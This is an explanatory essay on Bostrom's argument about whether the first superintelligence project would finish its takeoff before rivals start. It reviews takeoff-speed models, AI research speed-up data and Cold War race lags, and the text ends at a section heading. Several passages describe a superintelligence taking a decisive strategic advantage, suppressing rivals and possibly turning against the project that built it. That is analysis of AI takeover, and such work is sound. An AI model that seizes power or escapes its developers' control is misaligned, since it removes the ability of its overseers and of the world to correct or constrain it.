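# The argument that a fast AI takeoff would be over before a rival project could start its own

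## What the argument claims and what it assumes

A superintelligence is an artificial mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. People who expect someone to build one disagree about how many there will be at first. One project might get there so far ahead of the rest that it could settle the future by itself, or several might arrive close together and have to compete, bargain or fight. The best-known argument for a single winner, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), compares the time an AI system would need to climb from human level to superintelligence with the time that usually separates a leading technology project from its nearest competitor. If the climb is shorter, the leading project finishes it before its competitor has begun its own.

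The argument matters because, if a single project wins, nearly everything depends on the project's aims and how careful it was, whereas treaties, markets and the balance of power still matter if there are several winners. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay comparing these outcomes, most discussion of AI until recently assumed a single winner, sometimes because the writers expected a very fast takeoff and sometimes for no stated reason. A milder form of the idea is common in current policy. RAND, an American research institute, has modelled the international race to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across the board) as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of moving first and dangers such as loss of control or conflict between great powers.

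### The terms

Bostrom plots the capability of the most advanced AI system over time as a curve. The *human baseline* on this curve is the ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. Bostrom fixes it at its 2014 level, so it stays the same even if people later become more capable. *Strong superintelligence* is a level of intelligence vastly greater than present humanity's combined intelligence. The *takeoff* is the passage from the human baseline to strong superintelligence, and the *takeoff duration*, T, is the calendar time one project needs for it.

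The levels that mark the start and end of a takeoff are both more demanding than they may sound. The baseline concerns general ability, so a system that beats every grandmaster at chess has not started a takeoff. Being only somewhat cleverer than the cleverest living person is not enough to finish one.

Somewhere on the way up, the system may pass the *crossover point*, the moment when it contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the outside world together. Bostrom writes this as an inequality between amounts of "optimization power", by which he means design effort weighted by its quality:

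O(system) > O(project) + O(world)

At first, people do most of the work of improving the system, whether inside the project or outside it. Once the system does most of this work itself, any gain in its ability also adds substantially to the effort behind the next gain. A takeoff can therefore be slow for most of its length and very fast at the end.

The *leader* is the first project to reach the start of takeoff, and the *runner-up* is the second to do so. The *lag*, L, or the leader's lead, is the calendar time between the leader reaching a given capability and the runner-up reaching it. There is *overlap* if the runner-up starts its takeoff before the leader has finished.

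A lag in months is easy to confuse with the *capability gap*, which is how much more capable the leader's system is at one moment. Two projects can stay six months apart while the capability gap goes from trivial to enormous, because six months of work adds little capability early in a takeoff and may add a great deal after the crossover point.

A project has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its technological and other advantages would be enough for it to dominate the world completely, whether or not it uses them. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. That agency could be a tyrant or a machine, but Bostrom also counts a world democracy, or a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves, as a possible singleton. A project with a decisive strategic advantage might use it to create a singleton, but it might not. The United States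 may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one, while it alone had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, and no singleton followed.

### Bostrom's first-cut analysis

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether there will be one superintelligent power or many. According to what he calls a first-cut analysis, if a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly complete it before any other project starts its own. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects could plausibly go through it at the same time. All of them would gain enormously, but none would ever be far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. A takeoff of moderate length could go either way.

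Bostrom's labels of fast, moderate and slow come from the previous chapter, where he sorts takeoffs by how much time they would leave people to react. A fast takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, leaves almost none. A moderate one, lasting months or years, leaves some chance to respond but little time to analyse the situation or build new institutions. A slow one, lasting decades or centuries, leaves plenty of time. The borders shift slightly between the two chapters (the earlier one omits weeks, and the later one counts them as fast), but this makes little difference here. Whether there is one project or several depends on how T compares with L.

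Measured from the moment the leader reaches the human baseline, the leader finishes its takeoff at time T and the runner-up starts at time L. If L is six months and T is two weeks, the leader finishes about five and a half months before the runner-up starts. If T is instead five years, and the runner-up progresses no faster than the leader, the two projects are in takeoff at the same time for four and a half years.

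Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. A takeoff has a start and an end, a time T apart.
2. The runner-up reaches the start a time L after the leader.
3. L is typically months to years.
4. T is shorter than L.

   Hence the leader finishes before the runner-up starts, and there is no overlap.

5. A superintelligence without an equal can prevent rivals from arising.

   Hence the leader faces no rival.

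Bostrom does not number his steps, and he draws the material for them from different places. Premises 1 and 2 are little more than definitions, though they assume that a takeoff has a start and an end definite enough to date. The claim that lags run from months to years is empirical, and Bostrom bases it on six military and space races of the twentieth century. He also argues that lags will not shrink to nothing, because some projects will always happen to have better staff, leadership or ideas.

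The number of competitors also matters, as Bostrom notes. If finishing times vary around an average, the gap between the first and second projects to finish tends to be smaller when more are competing. He expects few competitors, because any one technological goal usually has no more than a handful of serious contenders.

The claim that T is shorter than L is a forecast about AI, and it is the most contestable step in the argument that the takeoffs will not overlap. Bostrom argues for it separately. He thinks that a takeoff, if one happens, will probably be explosive, but he does not rule out a slow one. Readers who reject the forecast can still accept that if T is shorter than L, the takeoffs do not overlap. The argument also does not depend on when the takeoff begins. Someone could expect human-level AI to be a century away and still think that the first project to reach it would finish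 its takeoff before a rival started one.

That L is typically months to years does not quite establish that T is shorter than L in a particular race. This hardly matters for a takeoff of days, because a rival could start its own in time only if the race were closer than almost any on record. It matters a good deal for a takeoff of eight months, because an ordinary lag could be shorter or longer than that. Bostrom can therefore use the same reasoning to be nearly certain about fast takeoffs and noncommittal about moderate ones.

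The premise that the leader could prevent rivals is a claim about power, and the timing of the takeoff does not support it. Bostrom argues for it separately, saying that a sufficiently capable system with no intelligent opposition could acquire any abilities it initially lacked, including those needed for technological research, strategy, persuasion and hacking. He concludes that a project controlling the world's first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. He also warns that the system might assert itself against the project that built it, so the people leading at the start may not be the leader at the end.

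### Assumptions the premises leave out

The conclusion also depends on the lag staying the same while progress speeds up. The historical lags come from races in which humans did all the research. Applying them to AI means assuming that a runner-up one year behind before the takeoff is still one year behind once AI systems are doing much of the work. If the runner-up can use AI tools nearly as good as the leader's, the work it has left to reach the baseline might take weeks instead of a year, and L would shrink as progress sped up.

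The argument also assumes that the runner-up must repeat the leader's work independently. But an AI system is software, and a rival that stole a working copy would start from the point the leader had reached at the time of the theft. Bostrom himself remarks in an endnote that an early self-improving AI might be especially easy to steal, since it could be moved over a network or on a portable memory device. Published ideas have a similar but weaker effect, because they let the runner-up avoid the leader's dead ends.

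Finally, the argument assumes that the superintelligence, or the people who control it, will want to prevent rivals and will do so before one becomes strong enough to resist. Bostrom treats whether a superintelligence would do this as a separate question from whether it could. He lists reasons why a human government might hold back, including the cost of a conquest, uncertainty about its outcome and the fear of being overthrown by its own allies, and he argues that most of these would matter less to a superintelligent machine.

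### No overlap and no rival

The premises yield a weak conclusion, that the two takeoffs would not overlap, and a strong one, that the leading project would have no rival. Either can be true without the other, so it is a mistake to infer the strong conclusion from the weak one.

A leader might finish its takeoff alone and then do nothing to stop the others. It might be cautious, its government might forbid interference, or its system might have no interest in ruling anyone. The runner-up then starts its own takeoff, and the world ends up with two superintelligences even though their takeoffs never overlapped.

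A leader might also end up with no effective rival even if another project begins its takeoff before the leader's is over. Suppose the runner-up starts its takeoff a time L after the leader, and both takeoffs last a time T. The leader finishes L before the runner-up, so it is the only strong superintelligence for that period, whether T is a week or a decade. The length of the takeoff affects how capable the runner-up is during that period. If T is shorter than L, the runner-up is still below the human baseline when the leader finishes and has very little means of defending itself. If T is much longer than L, the runner-up is already close to strong superintelligence and may be able to protect itself or strike back.

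Bostrom recognizes this and says his initial analysis needs a further step. He regards the decisive question as how many projects come out of the takeoff so close together in capability that none has a decisive strategic advantage. In his example, a takeoff lasts one year and the lag is six months, so the projects overlap, but the leader still wins outright. A lack of overlap is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the leader to have no rival. It does make the strong conclusion much easier to defend, because a leader that finishes before anyone else starts faces opponents with no comparable system.

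### The idea before 2014

The idea behind the argument is much older than Bostrom's book. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good published his speculations about the first "ultraintelligent" machine, including the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems find it easier to make themselves smarter still. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky then spelled out the strategic consequence of coming first. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, described a "first-mover effect", in which the outcome for intelligent life from Earth depends primarily on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some key threshold, such as the point at which self-improvement sustains itself. Bostrom knew the chapter because he and Cirkovic edited the book it appeared in, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

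Yudkowsky's precedent was the human species. Chimpanzees are very close to us by evolutionary standards, but humans crossed the relevant thresholds a little earlier and ended up with all the technology. He concluded that if there is a first-mover effect, someone has to build a safe AI only once, but must do it on the first attempt and before anyone else builds one to a lower standard. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but did not claim he could prove it. He recommended planning for them anyway, because plans made for slow growth would fail catastrophically if a jump came, while preparation for a jump would still be useful if it did not.

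The same year, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had a long exchange of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would make such a plan believable, and a few days later listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor will outdo the second best, including the number of competitors, how much earlier wins help with later ones, and how much information leaks between competitors. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further progress. Leaks tend to shorten L, and recursivity tends to shorten T.

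In 2014, Bostrom put numbers to the comparison, setting a range of takeoff durations against the lags in actual technology races. Even some people who doubted that AI would arrive quickly partly agreed with this form of the argument. In the online reading group for which KatjaGrace (2014) wrote *Superintelligence 7*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such rapid changes, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

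## How long a takeoff would last, and where the clock starts

Estimates of the length of a takeoff range from hours to decades, partly because people define its start and end differently. Bostrom's T runs from the human baseline to strong superintelligence. In economic models of AI progress, the takeoff usually starts when AI systems can do all the work of AI research, and in some it ends when progress reaches a certain pace, whatever the systems can do by then. An eighteen-month period that counts as the whole takeoff under one definition may therefore be only the steepest part under another.

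### Where the clock starts and stops

The start of Bostrom's takeoff is hard to date because current AI systems are so uneven. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, while OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. No agreed test could identify the month when such a system matched a representative adult overall. The end is no easier to date, since nobody has a measure of humanity's combined intelligence.

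Full automation of AI research is a narrower starting point than Bostrom's and easier to observe. Chan and colleagues think it may well happen before most other work is automated, because AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. If they are right, measuring from this point starts the clock earlier than Bostrom does, so the same takeoff would be counted as longer.

Some forecasters start the clock earlier still. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a milestone called the "Automated Coder", the point at which AI has fully automated coding. A later milestone is superintelligence, defined as being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. That endpoint is well below strong superintelligence. The date of the Automated Coder is also very uncertain. According to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in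 ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, changing a single parameter of the AI Futures model could move that date from 2028 to 2049. Such a change would affect when a takeoff begins, but not necessarily how long it lasts.

The clock can also start at the crossover point. This leaves out the slow early part of the takeoff, so the measured time is shorter than T.

Even Bostrom's own labels differ somewhat between chapters 4 and 5, so it is safer to compare durations than labels. The difference is small for takeoffs lasting weeks but larger for those lasting years. A fifteen-year takeoff is moderate in chapter 4 but slow in chapter 5, where a takeoff lasting "many years" counts as slow.

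### Bostrom's equation and the 18-month example

Bostrom analyses the speed of a takeoff with one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how strongly a system resists improvement, so a system with low recalcitrance gains a lot from a given amount of skilled effort. Bostrom calls the equation qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms, but it shows that a takeoff can be fast because the effort grows or because the system becomes easier to improve. He expects the effort to grow in any case, because a promising project attracts money and researchers, and later the system itself helps with the work of improving it.

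In his simplest case, recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work of improving itself, so the effort applied equals the system's intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time that could be long or short.

His second case is the one with numbers. Suppose that people supply a constant effort, c, and that the system's capacity, I, doubles every 18 months. Constant effort produces exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as capacity rises, so Bostrom sets it at 1/I. Before the system contributes much, this gives

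dI/dt = cI

At the crossover point the system's own effort equals the people's, and the total has doubled. From then on

dI/dt = (c + I)I

Solving this equation gives the time, in months after the crossover, at which capacity reaches m times its crossover level:

t = 18 × log₂(2m / (m + 1))

The first doubling (m = 2) takes 7.5 months, and the next two take about 4.7 and 2.7 months. By Bostrom's figure, capacity has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months. At 18 months the formula gives infinity, which he takes as a sign that some physical limit would have taken effect by then.

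This takeoff lasts well over a year, even counting only from the crossover, although readers often associate Bostrom with takeoffs of days. If the system had doubled its capacity once between the human baseline and the crossover, it would reach a thousand times the crossover level about three years after the baseline. But the last tenfold gain, from a hundred times the crossover level to a thousand times, takes about a week, so someone who noticed the takeoff only at that stage would call it fast.

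The example is also not evidence that a takeoff would last more than a year, because the 18 in the formula is the doubling time Bostrom assumed, roughly the historical rate for computer hardware and software together. Had he assumed two months, the same formula would have put everything within two months of the crossover. He offers the case as an illustration, and elsewhere in the chapter he allows for doubling times of seconds if growth comes from better algorithms, or from hardware and data that the system has not yet used.

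In the equation, every improvement also feeds back into research immediately. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses *generation time* to mean the time one loop takes, from an improvement to the next system that can use it. He proves that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough, and he thinks it highly unlikely that they can. Changes to the software around a model may take seconds, but designing better pretraining (the long first stage of a model's training) takes months. Ord expects the quick loops to stop producing gains if nothing else improves.

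A minimum generation time keeps capacity from becoming infinite, but it does not make a takeoff slow. Suppose that in Bostrom's example an improved system takes over the research only once every three months, and everything else stays the same. After 18 months, when the original formula gives infinite capacity, capacity is about eleven times its crossover level. It passes a thousand times that level after about 23 months, only five months later. Ord also points out that progress may level off well below the limits of intelligence, for example because the training data or the type of hardware restricts it. In that case a project might never complete a takeoff in Bostrom's sense.

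### The charge that the grounds are circular

Bostrom argues for a fast takeoff partly on the grounds that recalcitrance might be low near the human baseline. A system that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at machine speed could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A project that began on modest hardware could buy thousands of times more. A system might stay below human level for lack of one insight, then rise far above it once somebody found that insight. A general-reasoning component might add nothing until it overtook the specialized components, after which the whole system would improve as quickly as that component did. The distance between a dull person and Einstein may also be tiny on the scale of possible minds.

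James Fodor, a critic of the book, objects that these reasons are circular, because each supports a fast takeoff only if some part of the process is already fast. The reasoning component can lift the whole system within days only if researchers can improve that component within days. A short distance on the scale of minds could still take a long time to cross. Reading a library quickly does not help if designing the next version of the system takes years. Fodor also argues that people working on a promising system would already be running it on nearly as much hardware as they could get, and he finds it implausible that only a single insight could be missing. He adds that research needs experiments, which a faster mind cannot always speed up.

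This objection to the forecast that a takeoff will take days or weeks is largely right. Bostrom shows that a fast takeoff is possible by describing circumstances in which recalcitrance would be low, but he has little of the evidence about rates that he would need to show it is likely. The library example is also weaker now, because developers train their models on much of the internet long before those models are generally as able as people. A system that reached the human baseline would therefore have little left to gain by reading it. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028.

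The hardware argument has held up better. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a run of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. If an expert-level system needed no more computing power than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Fodor is right that developers do not leave machines idle, but they can switch machines from serving customers to research once they have a system good enough to do it, so a very large workforce can start almost at once.

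A better reply to Fodor doesn't rely on these overhangs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on past research to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The key quantity is the *returns to research effort*, r. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Above 1, the growing AI workforce more than makes up for the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

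Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. The data come from years when people did the research, so the estimates do not presuppose a fast takeoff. But they are uncertain, and in two of the three subfields the 90 percent interval extends below 1. Computing power also grew rapidly in those years and may account for some of the progress credited to researchers, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them might raise r. On balance, these estimates are moderate evidence that progress would accelerate, but they are not evidence for a takeoff of days.

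### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Chan and colleagues turn these estimates into a timetable that starts at full automation of AI research. They write A for the quality of AI software and assume that

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

where λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research labor, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and r is λ/β. Averaging across the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is about how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so that a year's worth at the old pace takes about five weeks.

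Progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months. By then A has grown about 500-fold, but the calculation doesn't show whether a system with such software would be a strong superintelligence. The time is also sensitive to r. With β and the first doubling unchanged, it falls to about 9 months if r is 1.9 and rises to about 31 months if r is 1.2. Chan and colleagues leave limits on data and computing power out of the formula, and note that a single training run can already take three months or more.

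Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the same formula, run further, reaches infinity at about 17 or 19 months, depending on how one reads the 4.5-month doubling time. They stress that this is an illustration, not a forecast. Its closeness to Bostrom's 18 months is a coincidence, since he used a different doubling time and a different equation. Li and colleagues then let improvements arrive at random, which turns the single date into a spread of possible dates. In their model, the uncertainty about the remaining time stays proportional to that time as the end approaches, even for someone who knows all the parameters. A project in the middle of its own takeoff might therefore be unable to tell how soon it would finish.

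The newest quantitative model gives less reason to expect a short takeoff. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that earlier models treat many weak researchers as a substitute for one brilliant one. He separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. With fixed hardware and staff, acceleration can sustain itself only if returns on both are above 1. From recent data, he estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide intervals (0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52). Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of his simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

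Tadepalli estimates whether progress would keep accelerating, but not how long a takeoff would last. His central estimate of returns, 1.07, is barely enough for acceleration to continue. If r is 1.07 in Chan and colleagues' formula, with the same β and the same first doubling, progress takes about seven years to become ten times as fast, instead of a year and a half. The comparison is rough because the two models measure progress differently, but it shows that a modest change in one poorly measured number can lengthen a takeoff by years.

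Tadepalli notes that most earlier models, including those of Eth and Davidson and of Davidson and Houlden, start from full automation. He replaces that condition with the speed at which automation is spreading, which researchers can observe now. In his model, progress can accelerate without limit even though AI never takes over quite every task.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that AI's total cognitive labor grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does as much of the world's thinking as people do, the total must grow far faster than before. They estimate AI's present growth by combining three trends. Each year, developers use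 about 4.5 times more computing power for their largest training runs, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold, and improvements after the initial training add roughly another factor of three. The ten-year figure is not an estimate of T, because it covers new technology across the whole economy, including slow fields such as drug development, and a single project could complete its takeoff early in that decade.

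None of these estimates gives T as Bostrom defines it, but they suggest that if AI research starts to accelerate itself, the takeoff is more likely to last many months or several years than days. Bostrom classes takeoffs of that length as moderate, and the usual lag between projects may then be longer or shorter than T.

### Continuous progress

In 2014, Paul Christiano doubted that AI would bring very rapid changes in capability at all. The case for continuous progress is that before any system can do all AI research, developers will already be using systems that can do most of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarizes the gradual view as one in which weaker AI transforms the world, and gives warning of what is coming, before full human-level AI arrives.

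A jump from below the human baseline to far above it requires large, easy improvements that nobody has yet made. If thousands of researchers with good AI assistants have been looking for such improvements for years, few should be left when a system reaches the baseline, which counts heavily against a takeoff of hours.

Its effect on a takeoff of months is less clear, because continuous progress can still be fast. The curve that Chan and colleagues use has no jumps, yet progress on it becomes ten times as fast in 17 months. If AI has been speeding up research for years before the human baseline, progress may also be very fast by the time the clock starts, which would make T shorter.

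The length of a takeoff depends a good deal on how much AI helps with research before it can do nearly all of it. Tadepalli treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. With his value for how easily one task can substitute for another, automating half of all research tasks could raise output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. Automating 90 percent could raise it more than 350-fold. If this is roughly right, early automation helps, but most of the acceleration comes late, and progress could look gradual for years before it speeds up sharply. The AI Futures Project now also expects less of a speed-up before coding is fully automated, which is largely why its 2025 model puts that point three to five years later than its previous model did.

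### The speed-up so far

AI companies now publish figures on how much AI helps their own research, and the figures vary with what the companies measure. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it reflects the quantity of code and not its quality. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without AI.

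Kwa, a researcher at METR, concludes from the eightfold figure that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's total output (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree.

The staff poll is weaker evidence, because people may misjudge their own speed, and faster work is not always more valuable. Because speed and value can differ, METR (2026) surveyed AI users separately about how long tasks take and how valuable the results are to a team or its managers.

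Making researchers more productive does not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because research also needs experiments, which require computing power. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall rate of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain Anthropic now observes. Redwood is skeptical that Anthropic's staff are four times as productive, but it also thinks that making research labor forty times faster would much more than double the rate of progress.

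Other measures show how quickly the work itself is changing. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which found that by mid-August the company's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. They add that OpenAI's computing power grew over the same period and that people still had to steer the work, so the ratio doesn't show how fast research was progressing.

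These figures also suggest that the crossover point is harder to date than it looks in Bostrom's diagram. He adds human and machine effort together, so AI that doubles a project's research output contributes as much as the project's staff. If Kwa is right, Anthropic may already be close to that point, leaving aside work done in the rest of the world, although its systems have not clearly reached the human baseline. Yet progress has not exploded as it does in the 18-month example, probably because human and machine effort do not simply add up when experiments and a few difficult tasks limit both. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation are still too small for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that newer systems are probably approaching the level needed.

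## The six technology races behind the "usual lag"

Bostrom compares the forecast length of a takeoff with the usual lag in the historical record. That record consists mainly of six twentieth-century races between the United States and the Soviet Union, over technologies that both governments wanted for military value or prestige. For each technology, he gives the year each country first had it and the gap in months between the first country and the second.

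| Technology | Leader | Runner-up | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
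| Multiple-warhead missile | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The mean of the six lags is about 26 months and the median is 20, but no race had a lag near either figure. In three of them the runner-up took four months or less, and in the other three it took at least three years. This gap is a problem for the argument because a takeoff could easily last between 4 and 36 months. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, for example, AI research becomes ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. A runner-up as close behind as the Americans were with the first satellite would start its own takeoff well within that time, while one as far behind as the Soviets were with the fission bomb would start long after it.

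Bostrom describes the six figures as very approximate. In an endnote, he adds that a time gap is often somewhat arbitrary because it depends on which capabilities count as equivalent. The dates of the tests and launches show how much the gap changes with that choice.

### Checking the dates

The fission bomb is the most straightforward of the six cases. The United States tested its first one, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, according to Republic World's *Soviet Union successfully tested its first atomic bomb*. The Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949, according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*. The gap is a little over 49 months, and counting from Hiroshima would shorten it by only three weeks. The bombs were also close equivalents, because the Soviet designers copied the one dropped on Nagasaki.

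Bostrom's table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, but his lag of 36 months fits only a test in 1955. The endnotes explain that the 1953 device was the first Soviet bomb with fusion reactions, while the 1955 device was the first "true" fusion bomb, meaning that fusion supplied most of its power.

The American device, called Mike, exploded in November 1952 with the force of more than 10 million tons of TNT. In its two-stage design, radiation from a fission bomb at one end of a heavy casing compressed a separate charge of fusion fuel at the other. The Soviet device tested on 12 August 1953, nicknamed Sloika, had only one stage, in which ordinary explosives squeezed alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. *The Soviet Response*, a page on the history site Atomic Archive, puts this test nine months after the American one. The first two-stage Soviet bomb, RDS-37, exploded on 22 November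 1955. Bostrom counts this as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, and so does the US Department of Energy in *RDS-37, first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, November 22, 1955*.

*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) argues that American experts have been too quick to dismiss the Sloika, partly because of the politics of the 1950s. A US panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded from the fallout that the Sloika was not a two-stage bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the panel attributed no more than 20 percent of the bomb's power to fusion. But Mike got about the same share of its energy from fusion, so Bostrom's criterion would disqualify the American device too. An aircraft could also drop the Sloika, whereas Mike weighed some 80 tons with its cooling equipment. If the race was for a deliverable bomb, the Soviet Union was arguably ahead in August 1953,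 because the United States had yet to test a deliverable two-stage design.

A better reason for preferring 1955 is that the Sloika's power was limited. Soviet designers planned versions of more than a megaton, but by mid-1954 they had found that a bomb of practical size could hardly exceed half a megaton to a megaton without costly tritium. The two-stage design, used in both Mike and RDS-37, has almost no upper limit on its power. For equivalent capabilities, 36 months is therefore the fairer figure, though nine months is defensible.

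NASA dates the launch of Sputnik to 4 October 1957 and that of Explorer I, the first American satellite, to 31 January 1958, which confirms Bostrom's four months. But the length of this lag depended partly on what the Americans did after Sputnik. Their official satellite program was Project Vanguard, and the Defense Department authorized the army's Explorer as a backup only on 8 November, five weeks after Sputnik. A Vanguard launch failed in December. The army was able to launch Explorer twelve weeks after the authorization only because it already had most of what it needed.

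Bostrom's shortest lag depends on treating two different kinds of flight as equal. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961. Alan Shepard went into space 23 days later but did not reach orbit. John Glenn became the first American to do so on 20 February 1962, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964). Gagarin's and Shepard's flights both demonstrated a "human launch capability", in the words of Bostrom's table, but the lag between the first Soviet and first American orbital flights was ten months.

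For intercontinental missiles, Bostrom counts deployed systems with a range of more than 5,000 kilometers. The US Strategic Air Command carried out its first operational launch of an Atlas on 9 September 1959. The Soviet R-7 entered service on 20 January 1960, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-7 intercontinental ballistic missile*. That is a little over four months later, as Bostrom says. Other sources give different dates. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5* dates the Air Force's acceptance of the Atlas to 1 September, while Hallsell's *The ICBM turns 60* dates the first Atlas alert to 31 October, which would cut the lag to less than three months. HistoryCentral's *1957 US and the USSR Launch ICBM's* dates the R-7's entry into service to 9 February 1959, which would put the Soviet Union ahead by nearly seven months. RussianSpaceWeb's account of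 the R-7 is much more detailed, so its later date is probably the better one.

Flight tests also put the Soviet Union first. An R-7 flew most of the way across the country on 21 August 1957, although its warhead broke up about ten kilometers above Kamchatka. The first successful Atlas flight came four months later, but that early test version had only its booster engines. An Atlas first flew its full range on 28 November 1958, 15 months after the R-7's flight. The lag is eight months if it is counted from 29 March 1958, when an R-7 warhead first arrived intact. The race was close by any of these measures, but which country won depends on the milestone chosen.

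A date of first deployment also doesn't show how much of a technology each side had. The United States and the Soviet Union first deployed intercontinental missiles four months apart. But in June 1961, nearly a year and a half after the Soviet R-7 entered service, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty.

The last row covers missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. Bostrom gives only years for these, 1970 and 1975, so the 60-month lag is just the difference between the years, converted to months. The true lag could be anything from just over four years to just under six, which is long either way.

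### What the alternatives do to the averages

| Dates used | Lags in months | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's figures | 1, 4, 4, 36, 49, 60 | 25.7 | 20 |
| Soviet fusion test of 1953 | 1, 4, 4, 9, 49, 60 | 21.2 | 6.5 |
| Glenn's orbit | 4, 4, 10, 36, 49, 60 | 27.2 | 23 |
| Missile flights of 1957 and 1958 | 1, 4, 15, 36, 49, 60 | 27.5 | 25.5 |
| Glenn's orbit and the missile flights | 4, 10, 15, 36, 49, 60 | 29.0 | 25.5 |
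| All three changes | 4, 9, 10, 15, 49, 60 | 24.5 | 12.5 |

The mean stays between 21 and 29 months whichever dates one picks. The median ranges from 6.5 to 25.5 months, because with only six cases, a single race crossing from one side of the median to the other can shift it by more than a year. The median is therefore a poor basis for an argument. So is the gap in the middle of Bostrom's list, because part of it fills in if one counts only orbital flights or full-range missiles.

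Bostrom's claim that lags of a few months to a few years are typical still holds after all of these changes. He also says that the six lags are longer than a fast takeoff, which needs a small correction. He counts a takeoff of weeks as fast, and a four-week takeoff would last longer than the 23 days between Gagarin's and Shepard's flights. This exception disappears if Glenn's flight is the proper comparison.

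### Why some lags were short

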